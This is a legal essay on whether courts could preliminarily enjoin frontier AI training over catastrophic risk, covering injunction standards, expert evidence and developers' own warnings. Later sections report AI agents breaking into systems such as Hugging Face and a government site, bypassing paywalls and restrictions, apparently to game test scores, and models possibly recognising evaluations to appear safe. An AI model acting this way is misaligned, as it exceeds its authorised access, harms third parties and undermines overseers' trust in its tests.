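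### The cost of a mistake

John Leubsdorf, a law professor, gave this idea its modern form in a 1978 article, "The Standard for Preliminary Injunctions". A judge who rules before trial does not yet know who is right, so she will sometimes be wrong. Her mistake can irreparably harm either a plaintiff with a good claim, if she refuses the order, or a defendant who broke no law, if she grants it. Leubsdorf argued that she should choose the ruling with the smaller expected loss.

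Judge Richard Posner turned this into algebra in the Seventh Circuit's *American Hosp. Supply Corp. v. Hospital Products Ltd* (1986), a dispute over surgical staplers in the federal appeals court in Chicago. A small manufacturer had dropped its distributor the day after their contract renewed itself, and the trial judge ordered it to honour the contract until trial. Posner upheld the order. He wrote that a judge should grant a preliminary injunction only if:

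P × Hp > (1 − P) × Hd

P is the probability that the plaintiff will win at trial. Hp is the irreparable harm to the plaintiff if the judge refuses the order, and Hd is the irreparable harm to the defendant if the judge grants it. Suppose a plaintiff with a 40 percent chance of winning would lose $1 million without the order, and the defendant would lose $500,000 with it. Then P × Hp is $400,000 and (1 − P) × Hd is $300,000, so the plaintiff gets the order even though she will probably lose the case.

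P is the chance that the plaintiff will win at trial, not the chance that the harm will happen. The difference hardly mattered in the stapler case, because the distributor was certain to lose business if the manufacturer dropped it. In a suit over an AI catastrophe, the court must also estimate the chance that the catastrophe will happen without the order, which should be factored into Hp. Either chance can be high while the other is low.

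### Putting a catastrophe into the formula

Assume the following, purely for the arithmetic:

- The plaintiff has a 10 percent chance of winning.
- The order would prevent a 1 in 10,000 chance of a catastrophe that kills all 330 million Americans.
- Each death counts as a loss of $13 million, close to the value that the U.S. Department of Transportation used in 2023.
- The delay would cost the developer $10 billion that it could never recover.

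The expected harm without the order is:

1/10,000 × 330 million × $13 million = $429 billion

Multiplying this by the plaintiff's 10 percent chance of winning gives about $43 billion. The developer's side is 90 percent of $10 billion, or $9 billion. A judge who followed the formula would therefore stop the developer, even though the plaintiff will probably lose and the catastrophe will almost certainly not happen.

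The $429 billion is more reasonable than it looks. It comes to $1,300 for each American, and at a value of $13 million per life, people would typically pay about that much to avoid a 1 in 10,000 risk of death. But the plaintiff's own share is only $1,300, so the plaintiff can win only if the judge also counts harm to third parties, which Posner allowed on either side of the formula.

The formula also discounts the deaths by 90 percent because of legal uncertainty, which is unrelated to whether people would die. If training the model turns out to be lawful, the court made no legal mistake by refusing to stop it, even if everyone dies.

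The result depends heavily on whose lives the judge counts. The table gives the smallest chance of catastrophe that would justify the order, with the other assumptions unchanged.

| Lives counted | Total loss | Smallest chance that justifies the order |
|---|---|---|
| The plaintiff's own | $13 million | None, since even certain death is not enough |
| Everyone in the United States | $4.3 quadrillion | About 1 in 48,000 |
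| All 8 billion people alive | $104 quadrillion | About 1 in 1.2 million |
| Ten thousand trillion future people | $130 billion trillion | About 1 in 1.4 trillion |

The last row uses the philosopher Nick Bostrom's estimate of how many people could yet live on Earth. Nobody can tell a danger of 1 in a trillion from no danger at all, so a plaintiff who counts future people can win with almost any guess at the probability above zero. Philosophers call this problem Pascal's mugging, after a story in which an unarmed mugger gets the mathematician Blaise Pascal to hand over his wallet. The mugger promises to repay him with a reward so vast that even a minute chance of it seems worth the money. Bostrom has written a version of the story.

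The developer could do the same. It might say that a delay would let a more reckless rival build the first superhuman system, and that this adds a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing every American. The developer's side of the formula then rises to about $395 billion, against the plaintiff's $43 billion. Even a 1 in 114,000 chance would be enough for the developer to win, because the formula multiplies its harm by 90 percent and the plaintiff's by 10 percent. So whichever side guesses the larger risk tends to win, and neither has to prove much.

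Critics attacked the formula long before anyone applied it to extinction. Judge Luther Swygert dissented in the stapler case because he expected lawyers to present ordinary arguments as numbers. *Burying (With Kindness) the Felicific Calculus of Civil Procedure* (Mullenix, 1987) called Posner's attempt to reduce procedure to formulas "an abomination in theory and practice". Posner said the formula was not a new legal standard and only showed how the familiar factors fit together.

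The most damaging criticism for a catastrophe case comes from Douglas Laycock, a scholar of legal remedies whom *Preliminary Injunctions on a Blank Slate* (Bray 2026) quotes at length. Laycock thought that each variable is a range of possible events with their own probabilities, which no single number can represent even in theory. Estimates of AI risk show the difficulty. If nine experts put the danger at zero and a tenth puts it at 1 in 1,000, their average is 1 in 10,000. That is the figure that produced the $43 billion, so one expert's estimate would have decided the case.

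### Why the size of the loss does not help under Winter

Posner's formula multiplies the factors, so a very large number can offset a very small one. Under *Winter*, the plaintiff must satisfy each factor separately. A 10 percent chance of winning is too low to count as likely success, and a 1 in 10,000 chance of death is too low to count as likely harm. Either reason is enough for the judge to deny the motion without comparing $43 billion with $9 billion.

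This keeps plaintiffs from relying on a small chance of an enormous loss, but it doesn't restrict defendants in the same way. The Navy's success in *Winter* showed that a defendant's predictions can count in the balance of equities without proof that they are likely, so a developer could still argue that delay would help a dangerous rival.

The plaintiff's chance of winning may also be smaller than it first appears, because she has to win on several issues. Judge Julius Richardson of the Fourth Circuit, the federal appeals court in Virginia, made this point in a 2025 dispute over access to personal data held by federal agencies. If an AI plaintiff has a 60 percent chance on each of standing, the legal claim, the free speech defence and the remedy, and the four issues are independent, her chance of winning all of them is about 13 percent, so she is unlikely to succeed overall even though she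 is likely to win each one.

Posner and Bray disagree about how much the likely final remedy should affect the decision to grant a preliminary injunction. Bray thinks the judge should predict which final remedy she would choose, because a preliminary injunction is mainly useful for keeping that remedy available. If the plaintiff would end up with only a fine or a published safety report, the case for halting training now is weak. Posner thought a plaintiff with no hope of a final injunction might still get a preliminary one, because a poor final remedy makes early protection more valuable. Posner's view is much better for a plaintiff trying to prevent a catastrophe, but *Winter* is closer to Bray's. The Court there rejected a preliminary injunction partly because a similar permanent injunction would have been wrong.

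### Serious questions on the merits

Some federal courts still allow a limited trade between the factors, known as the sliding scale. The Ninth Circuit explained its version in *Alliance for the Wild Rockies v. Cottrell* (2011). The U.S. Forest Service wanted to sell burnt timber from about 1,650 acres in Montana, and had declared an emergency so that logging could start without the usual appeal. The court stopped the logging. It held that a plaintiff can win by showing:

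1. serious questions about the merits, which is less than likely success;
2. hardships that tip sharply in her favour;
3. a likelihood of irreparable injury;
4. that the order is in the public interest.

The judges in *Cottrell* weighed the permanent loss of an untouched piece of forest against a delay that, by the Forest Service's own estimate, would cost the government tens of thousands of dollars at most. In a case like that, the balance of hardships tips sharply toward the plaintiffs. The hardships would be much more evenly balanced if a court stopped a frontier developer for eighteen months.

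Other federal appeals courts disagree about whether this approach survived *Winter*. The Second Circuit kept its own serious-questions test in 2010. The Seventh Circuit still lets a strong balance of harms make up for a weaker claim, although in 2020 it stopped accepting a merely "better than negligible" chance of success. The Fourth Circuit abandoned its sliding scale in 2009, and the Tenth Circuit rejected a relaxed test in 2016. The D.C. Circuit has expressed doubts but hasn't settled the question.

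In *Starbucks v. McKinney* (2024), the Supreme Court passed up a chance to decide whether courts may use the sliding scale. Starbucks had fired workers who were organising a union in Memphis, and the National Labor Relations Board got a court order giving them their jobs back while it decided their case. The lower courts had asked whether the Board had reasonable cause to think Starbucks had broken the law, which the Board could show with almost any legal theory that was not frivolous. Justice Clarence Thomas wrote that the Board must instead satisfy the ordinary four-part test and make a "clear showing". Opponents of the sliding scale can now cite his opinion, since it requires likely success rather than a plausible theory. But the test he rejected was much weaker than the Ninth Circuit's sliding scale, which judges there still use.

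A plaintiff who sued an AI developer in federal court in California could therefore try the "serious questions" test. Her public nuisance claim might well raise serious questions even if she would probably lose, because no court has decided whether training a dangerous model is a nuisance. But the test would relax only the first requirement, likely success on the merits. *Cottrell* still requires her to show that irreparable harm is likely, which is the weakest part of her case. Justice Ginsburg's version would have relaxed that requirement too, but she was writing in dissent.

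*Michigan v. U.S. Army Corps of Engineers* (2011) is probably the closest a court with a sliding scale has come to this problem. Five states sought an order closing the locks in Chicago's canals because they feared that Asian carp, large fish that crowd out other species, would swim through and ruin the fisheries of the Great Lakes. The Seventh Circuit thought there was a non-trivial chance of an invasion and little doubt that the damage would be irreparable. It still refused the order because closing the locks would have disrupted shipping and might not have stopped the fish. State and federal agencies were also already working on the problem, and an injunction would only get in their way.

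A developer could quote the last part of that ruling if governments began supervising its training runs closely. Today the plaintiff could answer that no agency can order an American developer to stop training a dangerous model. But the carp plaintiffs were in a better position than she would be, because biologists had already found traces of the fish's DNA close to the lake.

### Sunstein and Posner on catastrophes

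In "Irreversible and Catastrophic" (2006), Cass Sunstein, a law professor who later ran the White House office that reviews federal regulations, argued for extra caution when a harm is permanent and people will learn more about it later. In such cases it can be worth accepting some losses now to keep the choice open, a benefit economists call option value. A two-month halt before a risky training run could be sensible even if the run is probably safe, provided that researchers use the time to find out whether it is.

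Sunstein's other reason is that a disaster that kills 100 million people does more damage than 100 million separate deaths, because hospitals, courts and food supplies fail as well. He thought regulators should therefore spend somewhat more than the expected loss to avoid such disasters. When they cannot put a probability on the worst outcome, he would sometimes let them follow the maximin rule and choose the policy whose worst case is least bad, provided that policy does not cost too much.

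Sunstein raised the main objection himself when he criticized the precautionary principle, the idea that regulators should act against a danger before anyone proves it. Precautions can also cause irreversible losses, such as money spent on the wrong risk or the death of a patient waiting for a delayed medicine. Maximin does not help a judge choose if the worst case on both sides is extinction, as the parties in an AI case might claim. Sunstein was also writing mostly about regulators, who have scientific staff and can change a rule as they learn more, while a trial judge has only two law clerks and the evidence the parties present.

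In his book *Catastrophe* (2004), Posner put the cost of human extinction at $600 trillion. He valued each life at only $50,000, partly because people pay proportionately less to avoid extremely small risks. He applied this figure to the particle collider on Long Island. A 1 in 10 million chance of disaster each year would mean an expected loss of $60 million a year, which cast doubt on whether the collider was worth running.

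His low value for a life would reverse the result of the worked example. At $50,000 per life, 330 million deaths come to $16.5 trillion, and the plaintiff's side of the formula falls from $43 billion to $165 million, far below the developer's $9 billion. The plaintiff could fairly answer that $50,000 suits risks of 1 in many millions, while 1 in 10,000 is close to the workplace risks economists use to derive the higher figures. But a calculation whose result changes 260-fold with one contestable choice is a poor basis for shutting down a company.

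Because nobody can estimate many of these probabilities, Posner suggested working backwards from what society will spend on prevention. If society refuses to spend $10 billion to prevent a loss of $4.3 quadrillion, it is acting as though the chance of that loss is below about 1 in 429,000. A judge could ask the developer's experts whether they are that confident. Some would probably hesitate, but an expert's unwillingness to rule out a 1 in 429,000 chance is not evidence that harm is likely, so this method would shift the burden of proof to the developer. For dangerous science, Posner proposed a federal board that could forbid projects that posed an undue risk to human survival. Creating it would require an act of Congress.

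### What a halt costs the developer

A plaintiff who gets past the thresholds still has to win on the balance of equities, where the judge compares what each side would suffer from a wrong ruling. Bray would count only harms that nobody can repair later. Any developer losses that the plaintiff's injunction bond would cover drop out of the comparison. So does the cost of obeying the law, since a company has no right to profit from an illegal activity if the plaintiff eventually wins. The developer's remaining losses are mostly its lead over rivals and staff who will not wait, and these are hard to price.

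OpenAI's pauses in 2026 are the best available evidence of what a developer loses in a halt. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), after the Hugging Face attack in July the company stopped its frontier models from running code or using internet tools in its research clusters, then restarted the work piece by piece. It also stopped reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. Its largest planned run was still on hold when it published this account on 18 August.

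The company reported "great cost and delays to frontier research" but gave no dollar figure. It said its new monitoring would use about 20 percent as much computing power as the work it monitors. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) includes an outside estimate of $4 million to $15 million for the computing used to investigate the hack. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that safety mattered more than any company's momentum, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. He still expected to release new models soon but said the pause would affect later ones.

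A second pause began in September, after a research model exploited a configuration error to reach the internet. This time OpenAI stopped all training of its most capable models and resumed training 11 days later, on 1 October (The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*).

A plaintiff would argue from this that a frontier developer can stop training and survive. A developer would reply that an eighteen-month injunction would last about fifty times as long as the September pause, and the cost would probably grow faster than the length of the pause. OpenAI's customers noticed little because it kept selling finished products and had new ones nearly ready, but they would start to leave after a year without a new model. OpenAI also chose when to stop and restart, and continued some smaller training in August. In *Winter*, Roberts rejected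 an argument similar to the plaintiff's, based on the Navy's voluntary shutdowns.

The September pause also improved safety somewhat. OpenAI set teams of AI agents to break out of its restricted environments, and they found previously unknown flaws, which the company says it fixed before resuming (The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026)). This is an example of Sunstein's option value, and it supports a short halt much better than a long one, since the company needed only 11 days. Bray similarly recommends orders that expire on a set date or at a milestone, when the judge can decide again with better information. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, thinks voluntary pauses should last as long as a laboratory needs to meet a safety standard, with no fixed length, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). The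 developer's losses would then depend partly on how quickly it met the standard.

Uthmeier, Florida's attorney general, has tried to use the developers' public statements as an argument about hardship. In his motion of 28 September, he called it "a rare request for an injunction where the Defendants themselves have publicly endorsed it" (Engadget, *Florida AG requests emergency order to stop OpenAI model development*, 2026). He compared OpenAI to Ulysses, who had his sailors tie him to the mast. Five days earlier, Altman had told the UN Security Council that AI companies should not train models unless they can make an extremely strong case that people will keep control of them. If OpenAI cannot make that case, then by its own standard it should not be training, and the order would not deprive it of anything it was entitled to.

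OpenAI replied that it had already paused, and that it wanted rules for "the entire AI industry — not just one company", according to Tom's Hardware's *Florida attorney general asks judge to bar OpenAI*. The second point is serious, because a company can want everyone to slow down and still suffer badly if a court stops it alone. But OpenAI resumed training three days after Uthmeier filed his motion, which weakened its first point.

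### Delayed benefits, foreign rivals and federal policy

The public interest covers everyone outside the case, including the catastrophe's other victims and the people a halt would hurt. About 600,000 Americans die of cancer each year. Suppose halting a developer has a 1 in 10 chance of causing a one-year delay to a treatment that would cut those deaths by 5 percent. The expected loss is 3,000 lives, or $39 billion at $13 million each. Adding the $10 billion cost of delay and multiplying by 90 percent gives about $44 billion, slightly more than the plaintiff's $43 billion.

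The 1 in 10 is as much a guess as the 1 in 10,000. A judge would want to know which treatment the developer has in mind, and why existing models, which an order against new training would not affect, cannot help find it. Benefits to patients may still be easier to prove than a catastrophe, because researchers can describe what those models have already done.

Competition is probably the developers' strongest argument, because an American injunction would not bind developers in China. If Chinese developers caught up, the injunction might have replaced one danger with another, and American courts and regulators might lose whatever influence they have over the leading companies. In August 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, spoke of the need to prepare for "the same kind of development happening outside of OpenAI" (Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026)).

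How much an injunction would help foreign developers catch up depends on how they make progress. If they work independently, an eighteen-month halt gives them eighteen months to catch up. If they progress partly by copying, stopping the leader slows them too. OpenAI said in January 2025 that DeepSeek, a Chinese rival, appeared to have trained on the outputs of OpenAI's models, which is some evidence of copying. Economists and intelligence experts would disagree about this in court, and the uncertainty would hurt the plaintiff, who has the burden of proof.

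The federal government could make the argument with more authority than any company. The Justice Department can tell a court what the United States' interests are in a case between private parties. In his December 2025 order on state AI laws, President Trump declared a policy of sustaining American "dominance" in AI with minimal regulation, so the department's lawyers would very likely oppose a halt. Judges defer to the executive on military and foreign affairs, as *Winter* shows, but they need not defer to a president's general preference for fast growth, which is not a law.

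A court may not have to weigh the harms if Congress has already done so in a statute. In *Tennessee Valley Authority v. Hill* (1978), the Supreme Court stopped a nearly finished dam to save a three-inch fish called the snail darter, though Congress had spent more than $100 million on the project. Chief Justice Warren Burger refused to weigh the fish against the money because Congress had already decided, in the Endangered Species Act, that federal agencies must not wipe out a species. If a statute forbade developers to train models that endangered human survival, a court could follow *Hill* and decline to weigh lost revenue, competition from rivals and perhaps even delayed medicines.

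No American statute gives humans that protection from AI developers. A developer would cite the veto of California's SB 1047 here too. The plaintiff could answer that the weaker law California did pass, which requires companies to publish their safety plans, does not permit them to put everyone's life at risk. But without a statute like the one in *Hill*, the judge has to do the weighing herself, using numbers nobody can verify.

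## Proving a danger that has not yet happened

Much of what a plaintiff could show a judge about a future catastrophe is second-hand: interviews, essays, surveys, the developers' own safety reports, and accounts of AI agents that broke into other people's computers. A judge would exclude some of this at trial but admits most of it at a preliminary injunction hearing, where the two sides argue about how much it proves.

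### What a judge may consider before trial

The federal rule against hearsay bars a statement made outside court if a party offers it to prove that the statement is true. Judges relax the rule before trial because the plaintiff has had little time to collect sworn testimony. In *University of Texas v. Camenisch* (1981), the Supreme Court noted that judges customarily rule at this stage on "evidence that is less complete than in a trial on the merits".

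In *Asseo v. Pan American Grain Co., Inc*, a 1986 labour dispute, the federal appeals court in Boston accepted transcripts that the employer called hearsay, because speed mattered and the evidence suited the purpose of the hearing. The U.S. District Court for the Western District of Pennsylvania relied on a similar precedent in 2025. The Tenth Circuit goes furthest, holding that the rules of evidence do not apply at preliminary injunction hearings. An Oklahoma federal court's *Order Denying Defs Motion to Strike* (2023) follows that rule.

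The most important precedent for a suit against a California developer is the Ninth Circuit's *Herb Reed Enters., LLC v. Fla. Entm't Mgmt., Inc.* (2013), a dispute over the name of the singing group the Platters. The judges rejected the argument that only admissible evidence can support a finding of irreparable harm. They still reversed the injunction, because the trial judge had found such harm with hardly any evidence of it. A plaintiff can therefore use newspaper articles to show irreparable harm, but the articles must contain facts that make the harm likely.

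Wittlin (2020), in *Meta-Evidence and Preliminary Injunctions*, criticises how loosely courts treat evidence at the preliminary injunction stage. Her main example is a television interview in which Rudy Giuliani said that Donald Trump had asked him how to impose a "Muslim ban" legally. A federal judge cited the interview when he blocked Trump's travel restrictions, although Giuliani was not under oath and nobody had cross-examined him. Wittlin argues that such evidence helps to show likely success only if it shows that the plaintiff will have admissible evidence at trial. On her view, an essay signed by a company's chief scientist would count for much more than an article quoting unnamed employees, because the plaintiff can call the scientist as a witness.

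Expert opinion has to pass another test. Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence requires that an expert's testimony rest on sufficient facts and on reliable methods that the expert has applied reliably. In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow* (1993), the Supreme Court listed questions that help a judge decide whether a method is reliable:

- Can anyone test the theory?
- Have other scientists reviewed it?
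- Do they generally accept it?
- Does it have a known error rate?

Judges apply the tests for expert evidence less strictly before trial. In *Defenders of Wildlife et al v. Boyles et al* (2023), heard in the U.S. District Court for the District of South Carolina, conservation groups wanted to stop a company from holding horseshoe crabs in ponds, because a threatened shorebird eats the crabs' eggs. The company asked the judge to strike the groups' expert. After a "less formal review", the judge found the expert's experience and analysis sufficient for now. He thought the company's objections mostly concerned how much weight the opinion deserved.

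A developer could object that this approach is out of date. Since December 2023, an amended Rule 702 has allowed judges to admit an expert's opinion only if it is more likely than not reliable. *Rule 702 A Circuit by Circuit Guide*, from IADC, an association of defence lawyers, quotes the drafting committee's complaint that many courts had wrongly treated an expert's factual basis and use of a method as "questions of weight, not admissibility". The South Carolina judge ruled eight months before the amendment took effect. The plaintiff could answer that the committee was mainly worried about juries, and no jury hears a motion for a preliminary injunction.

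A forecast of catastrophe does poorly under the *Daubert* standard for expert testimony because nobody can test it in time and it has no known error rate. The plaintiff's expert would do better to testify about something narrower that a judge could check, such as how often current models evade the software that monitors them. The judge could then hear the expert explain why these failures might get worse, and give less weight to any probability the expert assigns to human extinction.

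### What the developers have said

Under Rule 801(d)(2), a company's own statements are not hearsay when a plaintiff offers them against it, so the plaintiff can use them without any relaxation of the hearsay rule. This includes statements employees made about matters within their jobs while they worked there. Florida's motion against OpenAI and the nonprofits' complaint in San Francisco both quote developers' warnings at length. The table lists some of these warnings.

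| Speaker | Date | Words | Whose statement is it in court? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sam Altman | 2015 | AI will "probably most likely lead to the end of the world" | His own, but not OpenAI's, which did not yet exist |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive | September 2025 | A 25 percent chance that things go "really, really badly" | Anthropic's |
| Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist | 6 September 2026 | "This is a time that calls for extreme caution" | OpenAI's |
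| Jacob Coxon, a researcher resigning from Anthropic | 8 September 2026 | The two companies are "gambling with our lives" | Not OpenAI's, because he had already left it; perhaps Anthropic's |
| Paul Christiano, an OpenAI board member | September 2026 | "a meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term" | OpenAI's, if he wrote as a director |
| Anthropic, in its prospectus | Autumn 2026 | Advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" | Anthropic's |

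At trial, each statement would count only against the company that made it. Google could object if Amodei's estimate were used against it. Elon Musk spoke of "civilization destruction" in 2023, before SpaceX had an AI division, so the SpaceX companies in the San Francisco case could say he was not speaking for them. A judge may well overlook these distinctions before trial, but they still affect how strong the case will look later.

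The executives' statements are good evidence that the companies knew of the danger, which matters in a public nuisance claim, but weaker evidence that the danger is real. A developer would argue that an executive who voices concern has not made a finding. Amodei gave his 25 percent estimate in answer to a question at an Axios conference, and he gave no date by which things would go badly. According to Mint's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*, he meant outcomes that could destabilise societies or involve severe misuse, as well as existential threats, so his estimate for extinction alone could be much lower. Altman's 2015 remark, which Courthouse News quotes in full, ended by predicting that in the meantime "there'll be great companies", and his lawyers could call it a joke.

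Legal caution partly explains the warning about existential risk in Anthropic's prospectus. Companies that sell shares list every risk they can think of because investors can sue over one that was left out, according to Jay Ritter, who studies stock offerings at the University of Florida, in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. The warning is also conditional. In the wording quoted by Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*, the danger arises if companies develop and run advanced systems without enough safeguards and oversight, and Anthropic would say that it has them. But Reuters' *Anthropic warns AI may pose 'existential risks to humanity' in IPO filing* (2026) notes that few companies, if any, have ever told investors that their technology could cause human extinction, so legal caution cannot explain all of it.

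Christiano's statement is probably the most useful of these to a plaintiff. He has worked for years on keeping AI systems under control, and his statement was about OpenAI and the next few years or less. WPTV reports that he also did not think the company was "on track to reduce this risk to an acceptable level". OpenAI's lawyers would point out that a "meaningful" risk may be far from likely. The plaintiff could ask the court to make Christiano testify, which would show whether he had a probability in mind and whether he based it on private information or general worry.

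### Surveys and forecasts

The largest relevant survey is "Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI", which Katja Grace and colleagues published in 2024 with replies from 2,778 researchers who had published at leading conferences. Some respondents estimated the chance that future AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power, and their median answer was 5 percent. Others answered a narrower question about the chance that people's inability to control advanced AI would cause such an outcome, and their median answer was 10 percent.

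The answer to the narrower question cannot be the higher one, since a disaster from loss of control is also a disaster from AI. A defendant would argue from this that the answers depend on how the question is worded and that most respondents had no settled estimate. Only about 15 percent of the researchers Grace's team contacted took part, and those who did may have been more worried than the rest.

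Other groups give very different figures. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median AI expert put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3 percent. The median "superforecaster", meaning someone with an unusually accurate record on shorter-term questions, put it at 0.38 percent. Reuters reports that Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, puts the chance that AI kills humanity within a decade above 10 percent. The plaintiff could reply that the superforecasters have underestimated AI before. They gave it a 2.3 percent chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and it did so in July 2025. But underestimating AI's progress in mathematics does not show that they underestimated the risk of extinction.

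Courts often rely on surveys in trademark cases that ask shoppers whether two brands confuse them, but there the dispute is about the shoppers' state of mind. A poll of AI researchers records their opinions about the risk of a catastrophe, when the dispute is about the risk itself. The plaintiff's expert could still cite the poll, because experts in the field reasonably rely on such polls. Even so, Hubinger's figure would not prove that harm is likely before trial. If the risk is 10 percent over ten years, at a constant annual rate, the chance of a catastrophe in the eighteen months before a judgment is only about 1.6 percent.

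### Safety reports and the chance that they are wrong

When a developer releases a model, it usually publishes a system card, which describes the tests it ran and what they found. Some developers also publish risk reports. These documents may contain a plaintiff's best technical evidence, such as tests in which a model deceived its overseers, and she can quote them against the company. The company can insist that the judge read the rest of the document, including its conclusions. In February 2026, for example, Anthropic concluded that the risk of its Claude Opus 4.6 model contributing to a catastrophe through sabotage was very low but not negligible.

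The plaintiff has two good answers. First, those reports assess finished models, and she wants to stop the next one. Second, Anthropic has admitted a reason to doubt its own tests. In its prospectus, as quoted by Reuters, it described models' possible awareness that they are being evaluated as "a significant limitation on our ability to assess model safety". A model that behaves well because it has recognised a test will be rated safer than it is.

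"Probing the Improbable" (2010), by Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg, addresses this situation, and Johnson applied its formula to the particle collider. An expert's argument can be unsound because the theory is wrong, the model leaves something out, or the calculation contains an error. One of the paper's examples is Castle Bravo, an American hydrogen bomb test in 1954. The bomb's designers expected about 6 megatons and got 15, because they had assumed that one form of lithium in the fuel would not react.

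Suppose a developer's experts put the risk from its next model at 1 in 100,000. The judge thinks there is a 5 percent chance that their reasoning is flawed, perhaps because the model recognised the tests, and that the risk would then be 1 in 1,000. The overall risk is:

0.95 × 1/100,000 + 0.05 × 1/1,000 ≈ 1 in 17,000

That is six times the experts' figure, and more than four-fifths of it comes from the small chance that the experts are wrong. Lowering the 1 in 100,000 estimate would hardly help the developer, which would have to persuade the judge that the reasoning behind the estimate is more reliable.

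The argument therefore helps a plaintiff answer a developer's tiny risk estimate, but it helps much less in meeting the requirement that harm be likely. If there is a 5 percent chance that the developer's reasoning is flawed, the overall risk cannot exceed about 5 percent, even if a flaw would make catastrophe certain. To reach 50 percent, the judge would have to think that the reasoning is probably wrong and that catastrophe will very probably follow if it is.

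A defendant can use the same reasoning against a high estimate. If the plaintiff's expert puts the risk at 30 percent, but there is an even chance that his argument is flawed and the true risk is 1 in 1,000, the overall figure falls to about 15 percent. Doubt therefore moves both very low and very high estimates toward a moderate risk. A judge who used Posner's formula might stop the developer because of a moderate risk, but *Winter* requires more.

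### Independent tests

A judge will probably trust testers who work for neither side. The best known are METR, a California nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. METR mainly measures the length of the tasks a model can complete, counted as the time a skilled person would need. That length has grown fast for years, which supports a plaintiff's claim that the next model will be more capable than the last. This growth doesn't show that the next model will be dangerous, because a model that can do a week's programming may still do it as asked.

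The British institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) bears more directly on misuse. Its testers found a way around the safeguards of every system they examined, which weakens a developer's claim that its safeguards would stop a terrorist who asked for help with a pathogen. But the time the testers needed rose from about ten minutes to more than seven hours between two models released six months apart, so a developer could also use the report to show that its safeguards are improving.

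Independent reviews don't always favour the plaintiff. In October 2025 METR reviewed an Anthropic report on the risk of sabotage. It criticised some of the reasoning but agreed that the risk was very low. METR's staff could testify about their work in an American court. The court cannot compel British officials to testify, so the judge would probably have to rely on what they have published.

### What AI agents did in 2026

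Events that have already happened are stronger evidence than the developers' essays or forecasts. The nonprofits and Florida both list cases in which AI agents did things that nobody had authorised. Most of the table comes from Platkin LLP's complaint and WPTV's summary of the Florida motion, so the cases are allegations, though OpenAI has admitted the Hugging Face attack.

| Who was affected | When, in 2026 | What the agents did | Reported harm |
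|---|---|---|---|
| RubyGems, an online service for programmers | May | Attacked it during routine business tasks | Disrupted service |
| The Australian government | June | Entered a government health website | Unauthorised access |
| Hugging Face | July | Broke in with stolen credentials | Staff destroyed their own server clusters to try to stop the attack |
| ChatGPT users | Disclosed by September | Posted 53 of their images online | Loss of privacy |
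| Philadelphia police | Reported in October | Sent a false report | A false lead |
| The State of Georgia | Reported in October | Got past a paywall to vote count data | Unauthorised access |

The last two incidents involved Anthropic's models, and the others involved OpenAI's. By late September, OpenAI and its competitors were reportedly investigating tens of thousands of cases in which models had bypassed their restrictions. A judge can learn little from that total without knowing how many of the cases resemble the paywall incident and how many resemble the Hugging Face incident.

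The accounts also differ on details that would matter in court. WPTV says the Australian site held private healthcare information, while Tom's Hardware's *Florida attorney general asks judge to bar OpenAI from developing new AI* calls it a Medicare statistics portal. A witness would have to testify whether the agent could see patient records.

The delays may help the plaintiff more than the damage does, because a company that finds out weeks later what its agents have done cannot easily claim that it would stop something worse in time. According to the motion, OpenAI did not learn of the Australian breach until August, and it told the government in September through a routine inbox. Nobody traced the May attack on RubyGems to OpenAI's agents until September. The attack on Hugging Face ended on 12 July for reasons that remain unknown.

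A developer would answer that an intrusion into a computer system is far from a mass-casualty event. Nobody is known to have died or been injured in any of these incidents. METR, which investigated the Hugging Face attack, reported in August 2026 that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the test would score them, not to steal the answers or do damage. The plaintiff could reply that the harm happened anyway, and that if agents will break into another company's systems over a test score, they might do worse in pursuit of a larger goal.

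Suppose a sceptical judge had put the chance of catastrophe at 1 percent before the incidents, and thinks that events like these are five times as likely in a world heading for catastrophe as in one that isn't. The incidents should then move her odds from 1:99 to 5:99, which is a chance of about 4.8 percent. She should be a good deal more worried than before, even though catastrophe is still unlikely. Another break-in is likely, however, so a plaintiff who asks for an order against break-ins has much less left to prove.

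### When the experts disagree

Each side will have qualified experts, and the judge cannot exclude one side's experts just because she prefers the other side's theory. The National Academies' *Reference Manual on Scientific Evidence* (2025), which federal judges use as a guide, advises them to admit differing opinions if each meets Rule 702. The judge then has to weigh the opinions herself, and she can get help in several ways.

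Federal Rule of Evidence 706 lets a judge appoint her own expert, whom both sides may question. In the Lake Superior asbestos case, Judge Lord appointed Arnold Brown, a pathologist at the Mayo Clinic. Brown told the court that nobody knew what level of fibres was safe, but that as a physician he could not consider a known carcinogen in the environment "with equanimity". The appeals judges relied heavily on his testimony. A court hearing an AI case would struggle to find a similar witness, because most people who understand frontier models work or have worked for a developer, or have publicly taken sides.

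The court can also have someone test the danger. In a suit over money that the U.S. Interior Department holds in trust for Native Americans, a special master, a person the court appoints to investigate or supervise, found that the department's computers did not properly protect the trust records. As the D.C. Circuit (2004) recounts, the trial judge then ordered the department in December 2001 to disconnect the affected systems from the internet immediately. He acted on evidence of a weakness, without waiting for a theft. But the appeals court threw out a later order of the same kind, partly because he had not held a hearing to take evidence on the disputed facts. A special master in an AI case could arrange for outside testers to examine an unreleased model and report to the judge in confidence.

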